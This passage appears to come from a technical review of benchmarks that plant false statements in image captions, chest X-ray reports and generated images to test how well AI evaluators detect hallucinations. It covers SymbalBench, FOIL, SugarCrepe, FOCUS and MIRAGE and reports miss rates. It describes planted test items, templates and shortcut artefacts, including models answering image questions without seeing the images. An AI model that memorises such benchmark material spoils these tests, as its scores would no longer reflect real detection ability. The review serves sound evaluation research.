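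Radiology reports often disagree with the images they describe. In *Caveats in Generating Medical Imaging Labels from Radiology Reports* (2019), expert radiologists reviewed 1,000 chest X-ray studies, most of which had at least one finding. The findings that software extracted from the reports represented only 55.6% of those in the images. Omissions from the reports explain only part of this gap, because the software also misread some reports and radiologists disagreed about borderline cases such as a slightly enlarged heart. *VisualCheXbert* (2021) also describes X-rays for which radiologists labelled a condition as absent from the report but present in the image.

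Neither study shows how often patients in SymbalBench actually have the disease planted in their reports, but an invented example illustrates why the rate could differ between patients. Suppose 20 of 100 patients without a chest tube have air around a lung, and 12 of their reports mention it. Of the 88 reports that don't mention it, 8 (9%) belong to patients who have it. Suppose also that 50 of 100 patients with a chest tube have the condition, and 30 of their reports mention it. Of the 70 reports that don't mention it, 20 (29%) belong to patients who have it. If a sentence describing air around a lung were added to these reports as an error, it would be true about three times as often for patients with a chest tube.

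The assumption that the condition is more common in patients with a chest tube is realistic, since doctors insert chest tubes to drain air or fluid from around the lungs. This link makes the error plausible for a captioner, but it also makes the error's label less reliable. Physicians' annotations would help, but only for the X-rays and diseases they cover.

### One pattern per dataset

Each dataset in SymbalBench has exactly one planted pattern, which makes the answer easy to score but also makes the task easier than checking a real captioner. People wrote the rest of the text, so nearly all the false statements in a photograph dataset are about the same object. Even at V = 0.3, where most of the false mentions of a handbag occur without a bus, an evaluator that could recognise false sentences would find that almost all of them mention handbags, and would identify *t* immediately.

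A captioner's mistakes are more varied than planted ones. Some belong to no pattern, and Varma and colleagues report three patterns in LLaVA-1.5-7B's captions. They suggest Symbal could look for several patterns by examining the few most suspicious groups of sentences instead of only the top one. SymbalBench can't test how well this works, because its datasets never have more than one correct answer.

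The benchmark also doesn't measure false alarms. Every dataset contains an error, so an evaluator can always name a pair without penalty. But someone checking a new captioner doesn't know in advance whether it has a recurring error. If an evaluator reports a pattern in every set of captions, people will end up looking for problems that don't exist.

Both gaps would be easy to fill. The designers could plant two or three pairs in the same captions and score an evaluator on how many it finds. They could also add 100 false handbags without regard to the buses, creating a common error not tied to any visual feature. The original 4,349 captions could serve as a dataset where the right answer is "no pattern".

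## How well automated methods find the planted pattern

The only published scores on SymbalBench so far appear to come from its designers, Varma and colleagues, who developed a dataset-level evaluator, Symbal, alongside the benchmark. Symbal finds the false fact *t* in the captions, then looks for the visual feature *v* in the images whose captions contain *t*. It needs only the images and captions. DASH, which Augustin and colleagues used to find clusters of misleading images, instead has to query the captioner itself.

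### How Symbal works

For photographs, Symbal follows six steps:

1. Split every caption into sentences and convert each sentence into a vector, so that sentences with similar meanings lie close together.
2. Sort the vectors into groups with k-means clustering. Try several numbers of groups and keep the one that separates the sentences most cleanly.
3. Show each sentence and its image to a multimodal model, Qwen2.5-VL-72B, which answers 1 if the sentence is accurate and 0 if not. Pick the group with the lowest average.
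4. Have a language model list what each sentence in that group mentions, then name whatever comes up most often. This is *t*.
5. Take all the images whose captions have a sentence in that group, and sort them into groups too. Average the 1s and 0s for each group of images and again pick the lowest.
6. Have a model describe the images in that group, and name the feature that comes up most often. This is *v*.

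For X-rays, Varma and colleagues use models trained on medical data. In step 3, one model writes its own report on the X-ray and another, MedGemma-27B, checks each caption sentence against that report.

### What counts as a right answer

Symbal gives up to five guesses for *t* and five for *v*. Under Accuracy@1, a dataset counts as solved if the first guess for each is right. Under Accuracy@5, the right answers can appear anywhere in the two lists. A language model, Llama 3.3 70B, checks whether each guess refers to the same visual feature as the planted answer, so "purse" can match "handbag".

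Symbal solves 63.8% of the datasets with five guesses, but only about 43% with one. For the bus photographs, a list such as "street, people, bus, car, building" would count as correct, but a user would still have to work out which of the five goes with the handbag. Extra guesses also give the grader more chances to accept a wrong answer. If it accepted 2% of unrelated phrases, it would accept at least one of five wrong guesses about 10% of the time.

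### Results

Varma and colleagues compared Symbal with language models that received part of a dataset in a single prompt. The best language model, GPT-OSS 120B, solved at most 17.1% of the datasets, although the paper's separate figures for photographs and X-rays imply 16.4%. Results in the table are for five guesses unless marked otherwise.

| | Photographs, no references | Photographs, with references | X-rays, no references | X-rays, with references |
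|---|---|---|---|---|
| Symbal finds *t* | 94.2% | 82.8% | 75.0% | 95.0% |
| Symbal finds *v* | 69.7% | 52.2% | 36.7% | 53.3% |
| Symbal finds both | 69.7% | 51.9% | 28.3% | 48.3% |
| Symbal finds both with one guess each | 49.2% | 41.1% | 6.7% | 25.0% |
| GPT-OSS 120B finds both | 13.9% | 17.2% | 21.7% | 11.7% |

Symbal's lead is large on photographs but small on X-rays without references, where it solved 17 of the 60 datasets and GPT-OSS solved 13. With one guess per dataset, Symbal solved only four.

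Symbal may also have found some of the X-ray features by luck. On photographs, it never found *v* in the 21 datasets where it missed *t*, which makes sense because it was then looking at the wrong images. On X-rays without references, it found *v* in 17 of the 45 datasets where it had found *t* (38%) and in 5 of the 15 where it hadn't (33%). These numbers are small, and in some of the 15 it may have picked the right sentences but named them badly. Still, the similar rates suggest that Symbal often gets *v* right by listing devices that are common in chest X-rays anyway.

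All of these scores may be slightly too high, because Varma and colleagues chose the models for each step by their performance on the same 420 datasets. The combination they chose for X-rays found *v* in 22 datasets and the runner-up found it in 19, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

### Why references help only on X-rays

Each photograph's reference consists of three human captions, which omit much of what the photograph shows. The prompt tells the evaluator to assume that the reference is correct, so it may reject a true sentence about something the reference doesn't mention. Varma and colleagues also think the sparse captions are the likely cause. The references also cause problems at step 6, where they replace the model-written descriptions, because Symbal can't name the bus if the human captions don't mention it.

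For X-rays, the evaluator can find the planted sentence by comparing the caption with the radiologist's full report, and one combination of models found *t* in all 60 datasets. The radiologist's report can also help with *v* by mentioning the device. Without references, Symbal has to rely on a report written by another model, which may contain mistakes. The score without references, 28.3%, is probably a better guide to how Symbal would do on a captioner's reports.

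### What grouping adds

Suppose the item-level evaluator inside Symbal rejects 70% of false sentences and 10% of true ones. It will usually reject 61 to 79 sentences in a group of 100 false ones, and 4 to 16 in a group of 100 true ones. The two groups are easy to tell apart even though many individual judgments are wrong.

Varma and colleagues used the photograph datasets to test a version of the method without grouping. It collected every sentence that the evaluator rejected and named whatever those sentences mentioned most often. Accuracy@5 fell from 94.2% to 65.3% for *t* and from 69.7% to 16.9% for *v*. With one guess, this version found *v* in 3.6% of the datasets, compared with 49.7% for the full method.

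False alarms probably explain much of this drop. If 10% of the 4,349 captions contain a false handbag, the evaluator in the example would reject about 300 of the handbag sentences, but also about 870 of the roughly 8,700 true sentences. Only a quarter of the rejected sentences would be about handbags, and most of the images paired with the rejected sentences would have no particular connection to buses.

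When Varma and colleagues replaced the evaluator that looks at the photograph with one that reads another model's caption of it, accuracy on *t* fell from 94.2% to 85.0%. Some information in the photographs therefore helps Symbal, even if the planted sentences could be found from the text alone.

### Why the visual feature is harder to find

Step 5 may be a weak point. It selects the group of images whose handbag sentences are most often false, but in a planted dataset nearly all handbag sentences are false, whether or not the image shows a bus. The averages should be similar for every group, so small errors by the evaluator could change which one Symbal picks. This matters most when the association is weak, because many images with a false handbag sentence then show no bus.

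A more direct approach would be to compare the images whose captions mention a handbag with those whose captions don't. *RadDiff* (Shen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes a method that compares two sets of X-rays this way. It samples 20 images from each set and has a language model propose differences. It then checks each proposed difference against the full sets by measuring how much better it matches one set than the other.

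RadDiff was tested on 57 pairs of image sets, such as X-rays with and without fluid around the lungs. It scored 47% for its first answer and 68% for the best of its top five, with half credit for partial matches. VisDiff, the general-purpose method it builds on, scored 2% and 4%. More than half of the improvement in first answers came from using models trained on X-rays.

These scores don't show that RadDiff would beat Symbal. RadDiff's test sets were built to differ in one finding, whereas the two sets of images in SymbalBench can overlap heavily. At V = 0.3 in the earlier example, 37% of the images with a false handbag show a bus, compared with 7% of the others.

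### Weak associations and small objects

Varma and colleagues also broke down the photograph results by association strength and by the size of *v*. Symbal outperformed the baselines even when the association was weak or the object was small. The baselines were easy to beat, since the best one solved fewer than one in five of the photograph datasets.

Any method that summarises whole images has trouble with small objects. *Understanding Autonomous Driving Datasets by Describing Differences between Image Subsets* (2026) warns that descriptions of complete street scenes tend to miss relevant differences. Its method instead crops the image around one object at a time and marks that object with a red box. Symbal might benefit from a similar approach.

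A dataset-level evaluator should find stronger associations more easily, and a related task offers some evidence for this. In *Automated Detection of Visual Attribute Reliance with a Self-Reflective Agent*, Li, Lopez Camuñas and colleagues (2025) built 130 object-recognition models with planted weaknesses, including a bird detector that responds less strongly when there is no beach. Their AI agent tested each model by generating and editing images, and described strong dependencies more accurately than weak ones.

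However, a strong association can make errors harder for an item-level evaluator to catch. *When Bias Pretends to Be Truth* (2025) tested methods for detecting hallucinations in text-only models. All of them did worse as the things named in the question became more strongly associated with the answer, and at the highest level most were barely better than guessing.

Both effects could influence Symbal's results with a real captioner, because Symbal relies on item-level judgments and its evaluator may share the captioner's biases. SymbalBench mostly tests the helpful effect. Raising V from 0.3 to 0.9 changes how often the captions put a handbag beside a bus, but not how strongly Qwen2.5-VL is biased toward detecting one there. The adversarial pairs come closer to testing the harmful effect, because their objects often appear together in real photographs.

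### Would stronger models do better?

The baselines were far weaker than the best models of 2026. On photographs, they were Llama 3.3 70B, Qwen2.5-VL 72B and GPT-OSS 120B, which Varma and colleagues chose because they are similar in size to the models Symbal uses. Each model received a sample of the dataset with text descriptions in place of the images, and had to name the pattern in one reply without running code or explaining its reasoning.

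Sampling alone can make a weak pattern hard to find. In a hypothetical sample of 100 captions with V = 0.3, ten might mention a handbag that isn't in the photograph, and only about four of those would describe bus photographs. The chi-squared statistic would be about 9, well below the threshold of roughly 20 needed when searching all pairs of COCO categories.

Varma and colleagues therefore show that Symbal beats a single prompt to a mid-sized model, but not that it would beat a frontier agent with tools. The closest evidence on such agents comes from *SleuthBench* (Jia, Remond-Tiedrez and colleagues, 2026), which planted patterns in data tables of 1,000 rows and gave six recent models a Python tool to find them. The models correctly answered 83.8% of questions about faulty data, such as which label stood for missing values, but averaged only 41.9% on questions about how columns affected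 an outcome. Scores on the latter ranged from 18.8% for Claude Sonnet 5 to 71.9% for GPT-5.6 Sol.

The average rose to 68.0% when the models received precomputed statistics and charts of each column's estimated effect, supplied as data. The models could have calculated much of this themselves, so part of their difficulty was deciding what to calculate. They did worse on questions in everyday business language (32.8%) than on those using technical terms (51.0%), which often named the analysis they needed.

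An agent checking captions would get even less guidance. *Searching for What Matters* (2026) tests a similarly open-ended task, again with tables. Its agent, HypAgent, has to find what influences an outcome without knowing which columns matter or how many patterns there are. It found 51% of 351 planted patterns, and 47% of the distinct patterns it reported were correct. Most of its failures came after it had noticed a relevant column, often because it got the form of the effect or the conditions wrong. Symbal has a similar difficulty, as it usually finds the false handbag but often misses the bus.

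A frontier agent could have a multimodal model list the objects in every photograph and check every caption sentence. The agent could then put the results in a table and calculate V for each pair. This would probably work well on SymbalBench's photographs, where even the weakest patterns are statistically strong, but X-rays would require a model that could read them accurately.

### Finding several patterns

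Real captions may contain several recurring errors, and related studies suggest that errors are harder to find when there are several. *Towards a More Rigorous Science of Blindspot Discovery in Image Classification Models* (2022) planted between one and three weaknesses in each of 100 image classifiers. The discovery methods sometimes failed because they merged several weaknesses into one. Li, Lopez Camuñas and colleagues also tested five models that responded strongly if either of two features was present. Their agent found both features in only one of the five models, probably because it stopped after finding the first feature.

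After finding a pattern, HypAgent tries to avoid this by removing the variation that the pattern explains before searching again. Symbal could do something similar by deleting the handbag sentences and rerunning all six steps. Testing this on natural errors would require a benchmark with known patterns. *GH-ESD* (2025) provides one for object detectors, using recurring real failures that experts labelled.

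### Are the planted sentences too easy to group?

Symbal may find *t* so often on photographs partly because the planted sentences are unusually easy to group. GPT-4o's 50 templates produce many identical sentences with identical vectors. Even when the templates differ, each sentence mainly states that one object is present, while the human captions around it describe whole scenes. *A Geometric Taxonomy of Hallucinations in LLMs* (2026) found that the vectors of highly structured text depend more on the template than on the words that fill it. The planted sentences could therefore form a group with almost no true sentences.

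A captioner's false statements may be more scattered than planted ones. A sentence in one LLaVA-1.5-7B caption describes a cluttered office and lists a nonexistent television along with a phone and some books. Symbal might put that sentence in a group about offices, where true sentences would hide the error.

Other evidence suggests that the templates matter less. LLaVA's own wording can be repetitive. For example, two of its false handbag sentences begin almost identically, with a handbag "placed on the ground". The planted X-ray sentences come from real reports, and Symbal still found *t* in 95.0% of those datasets when it had references. But the designers chose the 50 most common sentences for each disease, and these may be nearly as easy to group as templates.

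The designers could test this by changing the wording while keeping the photographs, pairs and association strengths the same. They could replace the templates with false sentences from real captioners, or have a language model add the false object to an existing sentence. If Symbal then found *t* much less often, that would suggest its current score depends heavily on the templates. They could also use the same templates to add true sentences about other objects. If Symbal groups sentences by template, it would put the true and false ones together, and the planted error would be harder to find.

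## How single errors are planted in answers, captions and images

To test an item-level evaluator, designers need to plant only a single mistake in one correct output, not a pattern across thousands of captions. The hard part is making a mistake that is definitely wrong but can't be spotted without looking at the image.

### Swapping one word

Shekhar, Pezzelle and colleagues (2017), in *FOIL it! Find One mismatch between Image and Language caption*, built an early benchmark of this kind from COCO's photographs and human captions. Each altered caption in FOIL differs from a correct one by a single noun. They made the swaps in four steps:

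1. Pair nouns from the same broad group of COCO objects, such as "bicycle" and "motorcycle". This gave 472 pairs.
2. Use 256 of the pairs for training data and the other 216 for test data, so that a model can't simply memorise which word replaces which.
3. Swap a noun only if at least two of the photograph's captions mention it, and only for an object that COCO's annotators didn't label in the photograph.
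4. Keep only the hardest of the resulting captions, about one in eleven.

The hardest swaps were selected using Neuraltalk, a captioner trained on COCO, which estimated how probable each altered caption was for its photograph. The most probable ones were kept, since a false caption that a captioner might well have written should be hard to reject.

In one example, a cat lies on a bed next to an open laptop, and the altered caption says "keyboard" instead of "laptop". All three raters accepted the caption, which is reasonable because a laptop has a keyboard. They also accepted a caption about "blue and banana" birds, in which the program had replaced the colour orange as if it were the fruit. Most swaps worked better. On a sample of 984 correct and altered captions, the majority of three raters was right 92.9% of the time.

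The best model that Shekhar and colleagues tested scored 64.1%, where guessing would score 50%. It recognised only 36.4% of the altered captions.

### Rewriting with a language model

A language model can change actions, colours and positions as well as nouns, and adjust the rest of the sentence to fit. In *Mismatch Quest*, Gordon, Bitton and colleagues (2023) had Google's PaLM 2 write false versions of accurate captions. For each caption, they chose at random whether to change an object, an attribute, an action or a spatial relation. For example, a duck "swimming in water" became a duck "flying in the air". PaLM 2 also explained each error, and another model drew a box around the relevant part of the image.

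Gordon and colleagues then used a text-only model to check that each new caption contradicted the original. This check can miss new captions that are true of the image. One of their originals lists a kitchen's cabinets, stove, microwave and refrigerator, and the altered version replaces the refrigerator with a toaster. The kitchen may have a toaster that the original doesn't mention.

In a manual check of 300 generated items, 91% passed. At that rate, more than a quarter of a million of the roughly three million items would be faulty. The items were used for training, where that error rate may be tolerable. The test set has 2,008 examples of mismatched images and text on which all three human annotators agreed.

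In *FINEMATCH*, Hua, Shi and colleagues (2024) had GPT-4 break each caption into a graph of objects, attributes, numbers and relations before changing anything. In an invented example, "Two brown dogs chase a ball" would give separate nodes for "two", "brown", "dogs", "chase" and "ball". GPT-4 might replace "brown" and "ball", then turn the graph back into a sentence, "Two black dogs chase a frisbee." Because the designers know which nodes changed, they can ask a model to find the wrong phrases, classify each error and correct it. FineMatch also includes retrieved and AI-generated images that may not match their text. Each caption contains zero to three errors, so a model that always reports an error will sometimes be wrong.

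Hua and colleagues filtered out rewritten captions with poor grammar, implausible content or a low CLIP score, and people checked and revised the rest. The CLIP filter removes errors that CLIP detects easily, so an evaluator built on CLIP would probably do worse on the remaining errors than on an unfiltered set. FOIL's selection step may similarly penalise evaluators that resemble Neuraltalk. To compare evaluators fairly, a designer should avoid choosing errors by how well one of those evaluators, or a similar model, detects them.

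Designers have applied the same approach to radiology. *ReXErr* (2024) describes a method, developed with radiologists, for adding errors to reports. The errors imitate common mistakes by people and AI models. An invented example is changing "No fluid around the lungs" to "Small amount of fluid around the left lung". The benchmark *CorBenchX* (2025) criticises ReXErr for putting exactly three errors in every report, leaving out left-right confusions, and risking reports that contradict themselves. If one sentence reports fluid around the lungs and another rules it out, an evaluator can tell that something is wrong without seeing the X-ray.

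### Errors that depend on one another

A single swap can easily make a caption contradict itself. If a caption mentions a dog in three sentences and a designer changes "dog" to "cat" in only one of them, the other two reveal the error. A captioner that hallucinated a cat would probably keep describing the cat, because each word it writes depends on the text so far.

In *ZINA*, Wada, Matsuda and colleagues (2026) planted linked errors in captions. Multimodal models had written the captions, and human annotators had found no hallucinations in them. OpenAI's o3-mini then inserted the errors and recorded which ones depended on others. The errors concerned objects, attributes, numbers, visible text, relations, and the names of people or places.

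Next, a program turned these records into a graph with an arrow from each error to the errors that depend on it, and removed any loops. It then created versions of each caption by deleting errors at random, along with the errors that depended on them.

Suppose the correct caption is "A bowl of pears stands on the table. The pears are green." The altered one is "A bowl of apples stands on the table. The apples are red." The program can undo only the colour error, which leaves green apples. If it changes the apples back to pears in the first sentence, it must also undo the colour error, or the second sentence would describe apples that the first doesn't mention.

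Wada and colleagues made 20,000 samples this way for their dataset, VisionHall, and used them to train a model that corrects captions. To test detection, they used 6,854 captions in which people had marked the natural errors. The mix of errors differs between the two sets, though they consider the sets broadly similar. Attribute errors make up 31.1% of the natural errors but only 15.8% of the planted ones, while errors in visible text are more than twice as common in the planted set. Anyone testing evaluators on the planted errors could correct for this by scoring each type separately and weighting the scores by how common each type is in real captions.

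### Edited images and the FOCUS pipeline

In text-to-image tasks, the benchmark designer has to plant errors in the images. Khan and colleagues did this for FOCUS, which also covers image-to-text tasks.

Khan and colleagues began with 600 image-to-text prompts, each with an image, and 750 text-to-image prompts. They chose each set by hand from seven existing benchmarks. Gemini 3.1 Pro wrote the gold answers and Gemini 3 Pro Image made the gold images. People reviewed these outputs, but the outputs didn't have to be perfect, because the researchers mainly wanted to know whether adding an error would lower an evaluator's score.

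Gemini 3.1 Pro planted errors in answers using the image, the prompt, the gold answer and instructions for one type of error. It returned an altered answer and a short description of the change. For images, Gemini 3.1 Pro wrote an editing instruction and Gemini 3 Pro Image carried it out. For example, if the prompt asked for a coffee shop, the sign might read "COFFEE" in the gold image and "COEFEE" in the edited one.

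Human reviewers then compared every altered output with its gold version and gave it one of five labels:

- **Valid:** the change makes the output worse, so a reliable evaluator should lower its score.
- **Score-invariant:** the change is harmless and shouldn't affect the score.
- **Incorrect:** the change is missing, badly made or doesn't match its description.
- **Not relevant:** the change has nothing to do with the task.
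- **Not sure:** the reviewer couldn't decide.

They also rejected errors that were too obvious or made no sense in context. This left 1,253 valid errors in text and 1,844 in images, as well as 473 harmless edits to text and 519 to images.

| Output | Group of errors | Valid errors | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Text | Visible details | 500 | A red car becomes a blue car |
| Text | Context and meaning | 178 | A kimono becomes a sari |
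| Text | Reasoning | 388 | Three dogs become five |
| Text | Long descriptions | 187 | A sunny beach has snow |
| Image | Objects and layout | 510 | A cup moves from the table to the floor below |
| Image | Coherence of the scene | 525 | Photorealistic people stand in a flat cartoon |
| Image | Physics and common sense | 477 | Shadows point towards the light |
| Image | Written text and symbols | 332 | "STOP" becomes "STO" |

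Khan and colleagues report 40 error types. Their detailed list has 18 for text and 21 for images, so the fortieth is presumably the harmless edit.

Some of the valid errors are not hallucinations. In 67 of them, the altered answer is merely vaguer, for example saying "vehicle" instead of "Tesla", and in 64 it leaves out an important detail. An evaluator that ignores these changes may be too lenient about quality but still good at catching false statements.

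An image editor may also alter textures or background details that it wasn't asked to change. Edited text mostly avoids this risk because a program can show exactly which words have changed. Reviewers see the original and edited images side by side, but they could still miss small differences that an evaluator picks up.

### Why harmless edits are needed

FOCUS includes harmless edits to measure false alarms. Without them, an evaluator that lowered its score for any difference from the gold answer would get a perfect detection rate.

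Harmless edits can also show whether an evaluator is reacting to the editing itself. If Gemini's changes tend to make sentences slightly clumsy, an evaluator might penalise the clumsiness and miss the false statement. Such an evaluator would also lower its score for Gemini's harmless edits, which should be about as clumsy.

Unaltered gold outputs are a less suitable control because they contain no edits, so comparing them with outputs that contain planted errors mixes the effect of the false statement with the effect of being edited.

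### Shortcuts in earlier benchmarks

Shekhar and colleagues checked FOIL for artefacts by training a neural network on the captions without the photographs. It scored only 55.6%, and they concluded that the wording offered few clues about which captions contained errors.

In *Defoiling Foiled Image Captions*, Madhyastha, Wang and Specia (2018) trained a simple classifier that received only a list of the words in each caption, without the photograph or the word order. It scored 89.3%, close to the 92.9% scored by human raters who could see the photographs. Adding standard image features didn't help.

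They then estimated how much each word contributed to the classifier's decisions. In 96.6% of cases, the most important word was the one that Shekhar and colleagues had swapped in. The word "ball", for example, led the classifier to identify the caption "person on ball on sidewalk passing newspaper boxes" as wrong.

The way FOIL divides its data probably explains part of this. Shekhar and colleagues used different word pairs for training and testing, but the replacement words were almost the same. Of the 73 nouns, 70 were used as replacements in training and 71 in testing. If "ball" appears more often as a replacement than in genuine captions, a classifier can learn to treat the word itself as a sign of an error. Keeping only the captions to which Neuraltalk gave the highest probability could have made this bias worse by favouring certain replacements. Madhyastha and colleagues found no such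 bias in related datasets with swapped verbs, adjectives, adverbs and prepositions.

An evaluator would have to train on FOIL to learn that "ball" was suspicious, but it could notice bad grammar or an absurd statement without special training. *SugarCrepe* (Hsieh, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) found that false captions in three later benchmarks could be spotted this way. In each benchmark, a model has to pick the correct caption for an image from a set that includes altered versions. One of them, ARO by Yuksekgonul and colleagues, creates false captions by swapping or shuffling words, producing captions such as "The grass is eating the horse."

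Hsieh and colleagues tested two text-only models on these benchmarks. One, Vera, scores how plausible a statement is, and the other scores its grammar. On nine of the ten tasks, at least one of them beat all 17 versions of CLIP, which received the images as well as the text. The table shows some of these tasks and two from SugarCrepe, which Hsieh and colleagues built to replace these benchmarks.

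| Task | Better text-only model | Best version of CLIP |
|---|---|---|
| ARO, swapped relations | 61.7% | 53.9% |
| ARO, swapped attributes | 82.6% | 63.4% |
| ARO, shuffled COCO captions | 74.3% | 44.9% |
| VL-CheckList, replaced objects | 82.5% | 87.9% |
| SugarCrepe, replaced objects | 50.0% | 96.9% |
| SugarCrepe, swapped objects | 50.0% | 67.5% |

### What SugarCrepe changed

Hsieh and colleagues had ChatGPT write the false captions and told it to keep them grammatical and sensible. For the caption "A woman standing behind a fence looking at an elephant," a rule that swaps two nouns can produce a fence standing behind a woman. ChatGPT instead wrote that an elephant was standing behind a fence and looking at a woman, which makes sense but is wrong for the image. People then compared the new captions with the images and removed any that were still true.

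ChatGPT's captions could still be slightly less plausible on average than the originals, so Hsieh and colleagues also balanced the dataset. For each pair of captions, they subtracted the false caption's plausibility score from the correct caption's, did the same for grammar, and placed the pair on a grid according to the two differences. Each cell has a mirror image in which both differences have the opposite sign. They randomly removed pairs from the fuller of the two cells until both held the same number.

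After this step, the correct caption is the more plausible one about half the time and the more grammatical one about half the time, so the two text-only models score about 50% by design. Hsieh and colleagues acknowledge that other shortcuts may remain. The correct captions in SugarCrepe come from people and the false ones from ChatGPT, so a classifier trained to recognise ChatGPT's style might still tell them apart.

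Hsieh and colleagues also showed that artefacts can make a training method look more effective than it is. Some researchers had trained CLIP on altered captions to make it more sensitive to details. Hsieh and colleagues compared ordinary training on COCO with training on captions with an added "no" or "not". The altered captions raised CLIP's score from 61.2% to 99.5% on a test with the same kind of change, but only from 85.6% to 85.8% on SugarCrepe's captions with added objects or attributes. The model had apparently learned to detect the added word.

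FineMatch uses human revision instead of SugarCrepe's balancing step. Its altered captions remain somewhat less plausible than the originals, a difference that Hua and colleagues consider acceptable.

### Right answers without images

Newer models can find subtler clues. *MIRAGE* (Asadi, O'Sullivan and colleagues, 2026) gave four frontier models the questions from six image and video benchmarks without the images or videos. On average, the models kept 70% to 80% of their normal accuracy. They often described images they hadn't been given, and the paper calls these descriptions mirages.

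Lucky guesses account for some of the accuracy that models keep without images. MicroVQA, a benchmark about microscope images, offers five answers per question, so guessing would score 20%. GPT-5.1 scored 61.5% with images and 43.8% without them, so it kept 71% of its accuracy. Subtracting 20 percentage points from both scores lowers that share to 57%, which is still a lot for a test of vision.

The most extreme result came from a small text-only model with three billion parameters, which Asadi and colleagues trained on 100,000 questions from a chest X-ray benchmark with the images removed. On the held-out test, it beat every frontier multimodal model and outscored radiologists by more than 10% on average. It must have relied on medical knowledge and patterns in how the questions were written.

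*Teaching Vision-Language Models to Decline* (2026) argues that if the text of a training question is usually enough to predict the answer, a model that ignores the image can do almost as well in training as one that uses it. More data of the same kind won't change this. The training data also contain no examples with a missing image, so they don't teach the model to say that an image is absent. In the study's test, at least one of five models answered 46.1% of the questions correctly without the image.

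These studies tested models that answer questions, but the same models often serve as evaluators, and the caption they have to check may also contain clues. A reference description can make the image even less necessary. When Wada and colleagues gave GPT-4o a detailed human description to compare with each caption, its detection score (F1, which combines missed errors and false alarms) was 29.4 with the images and 27.0 without them. These were natural errors, so artefacts of planting can't explain the small difference. GPT-4o probably found most of the errors by comparing the two texts.

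### Checks for a designer

A designer can check whether the text contains clues to the planted errors by running the evaluator without the image and seeing whether it still separates correct captions from altered ones. The rest of the prompt should stay the same. Asadi and colleagues found that GPT-5.1 did worse on most types of question when they told it that the image was missing and asked it to guess, so a baseline with that instruction can underestimate how much the text reveals. Some models may refuse to answer without an image. A random image avoids this but makes nearly every caption false, so the designer should check whether the originally correct captions still tend to score higher than the altered ones.

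The designer should also train a few text-only classifiers on part of the benchmark and test them on the rest. One classifier is not enough, because on the same FOIL captions one scored 55.6% and another scored 89.3%. Testing this way would probably also reveal SymbalBench's 50 sentence templates.

Some of FOCUS's errors are contradictions that an evaluator should be able to catch from the text alone, such as a bridge that is both open and closed. A high score without the image therefore isn't always a sign of a flawed benchmark. The designer can report contradictions separately from errors that require the image.

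Removing every item that a model gets right without the image can discard sound questions and bias the remaining ones against that model. Asadi and colleagues did this with three models and discarded 77% of MicroVQA. If three models guessed independently among five answers, at least one would be right on 49% of questions, so many of the discarded questions may have been sound. GPT-5.1 then scored 15.4% on the remaining questions with the images, which is worse than guessing, because the removal had left it with questions that it got wrong without the image. Asadi and colleagues therefore recommend the cleaned benchmark only for comparing the models used to clean it. SugarCrepe's balancing avoids this bias because it removes items at random from the larger of two matched groups.

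In ARO, an evaluator benefits from treating the less plausible caption as false. This rule may be backwards for real captions, since Saito and colleagues found that Llama-4 assigned higher probability to captioners' false sentences than to their true ones. An evaluator could therefore do well on ARO by using a rule that would hurt it in practice. To match the fluency of correct and altered captions, a designer can balance their scores and also have the model that writes the errors paraphrase the correct captions, so that both have passed through the same model.

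A benchmark's planted errors should come from a model family that is not being evaluated. In FOCUS, Gemini models produced the gold outputs and the errors, and Gemini 3.1 Pro was also one of the four evaluators. This could help it, because each altered answer contradicts one that a Gemini model generated as correct. It could also hurt, because Gemini may produce errors that it would also judge plausible and so tend to miss. FOCUS alone doesn't show which effect is larger. A designer could test this by having two or three model families each write gold answers and plant errors, then checking whether evaluators do unusually well or badly on items from their own family.

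People need to check planted errors against the image, because a text-only filter can't tell whether a pictured kitchen has a toaster. Hsieh and colleagues give the example of changing "a man and a child" on a sofa to "a man and a girl", which is still correct if the child is a girl. If 9% of the planted errors are true of the image, as could happen with a pass rate like Mismatch Quest's, a perfect evaluator would appear to miss 9% of them.

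The way items are shown to human checkers can affect which mistakes they find. The reviewers for FOCUS saw the gold and altered answers with the changed words highlighted. This makes it quick to confirm that an edit worked, but it draws attention away from mistakes in the rest of the answer. FOIL's raters saw a single caption and had to decide whether it was right. That takes longer, but it showed that people accept "keyboard" for a laptop and uncovered original captions that were wrong, such as one that called a bicycle a motorcycle. A benchmark designer could use the first method for every item and the second for a random sample.

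## What evaluators miss when single errors are planted

Khan and colleagues used FOCUS to test four multimodal models as evaluators: Gemini 3.1 Pro, GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Qwen3.5. Every model received the same prompts and ran at its highest reasoning setting. All four were recent in spring 2026, but stronger models have appeared since, so the exact figures are out of date.

### Three ways of asking

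Khan and colleagues asked for verdicts in three formats:

- Scoring one output: the evaluator sees the task and a single answer or image, and grades it from 1 to 5. It grades the gold output and the altered one separately.
- Choosing between two: the evaluator sees both outputs together and names the better one. It can also answer that they are equally good or that both are unacceptable. Each pair goes through twice, with the order swapped, because evaluators can favour whichever output comes first.
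- Scoring against a reference: the evaluator grades the altered output from 1 to 5 with the gold output beside it for comparison.

The table shows the share of planted errors that each evaluator missed with a plain prompt, by Khan and colleagues' count.

| | Gemini 3.1 Pro | GPT-5.4 | Claude Opus 4.6 | Qwen3.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Text, scoring one output | 32.3% | 44.1% | 41.6% | 40.6% |
| Text, choosing between two | 13.1% | 15.7% | 22.8% | 14.3% |
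| Text, scoring against a reference | 15.1% | 18.7% | 19.9% | 21.8% |
| Images, scoring one output | 46.2% | 53.6% | 53.1% | 54.8% |
| Images, choosing between two | 31.5% | 31.8% | 36.1% | 32.8% |
| Images, scoring against a reference | 21.7% | 30.0% | 27.9% | 27.8% |

Prompting evaluators for separate verdicts on several axes, such as trustworthiness and completeness, reduced misses to 25–33% for text and 33–47% for images when they scored one output, and to 18–26% for images when they chose between two. Adding only a grading rubric didn't help much and sometimes increased misses, as with Claude, whose misses on text rose from 41.6% to 47.6%.

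Khan and colleagues conclude that the most reliable format is to have the evaluator choose between two outputs along specified axes. However, they count misses differently in each format, so the table's rows are hard to compare.

### The hardest errors

When evaluators scored a single text, they had most trouble with errors in visible details and in context or meaning. In one example, the task is to count the fruit in a picture, and three strawberries become three raspberries in the altered answer. Evaluators caught many more of these errors when they could compare the original and altered answers.

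Some of the difficulty probably comes from vaguer or incomplete answers, which make up 131 of the 500 errors in visible details. Another 83 errors add an object that isn't in the picture, the type most like the false handbag.

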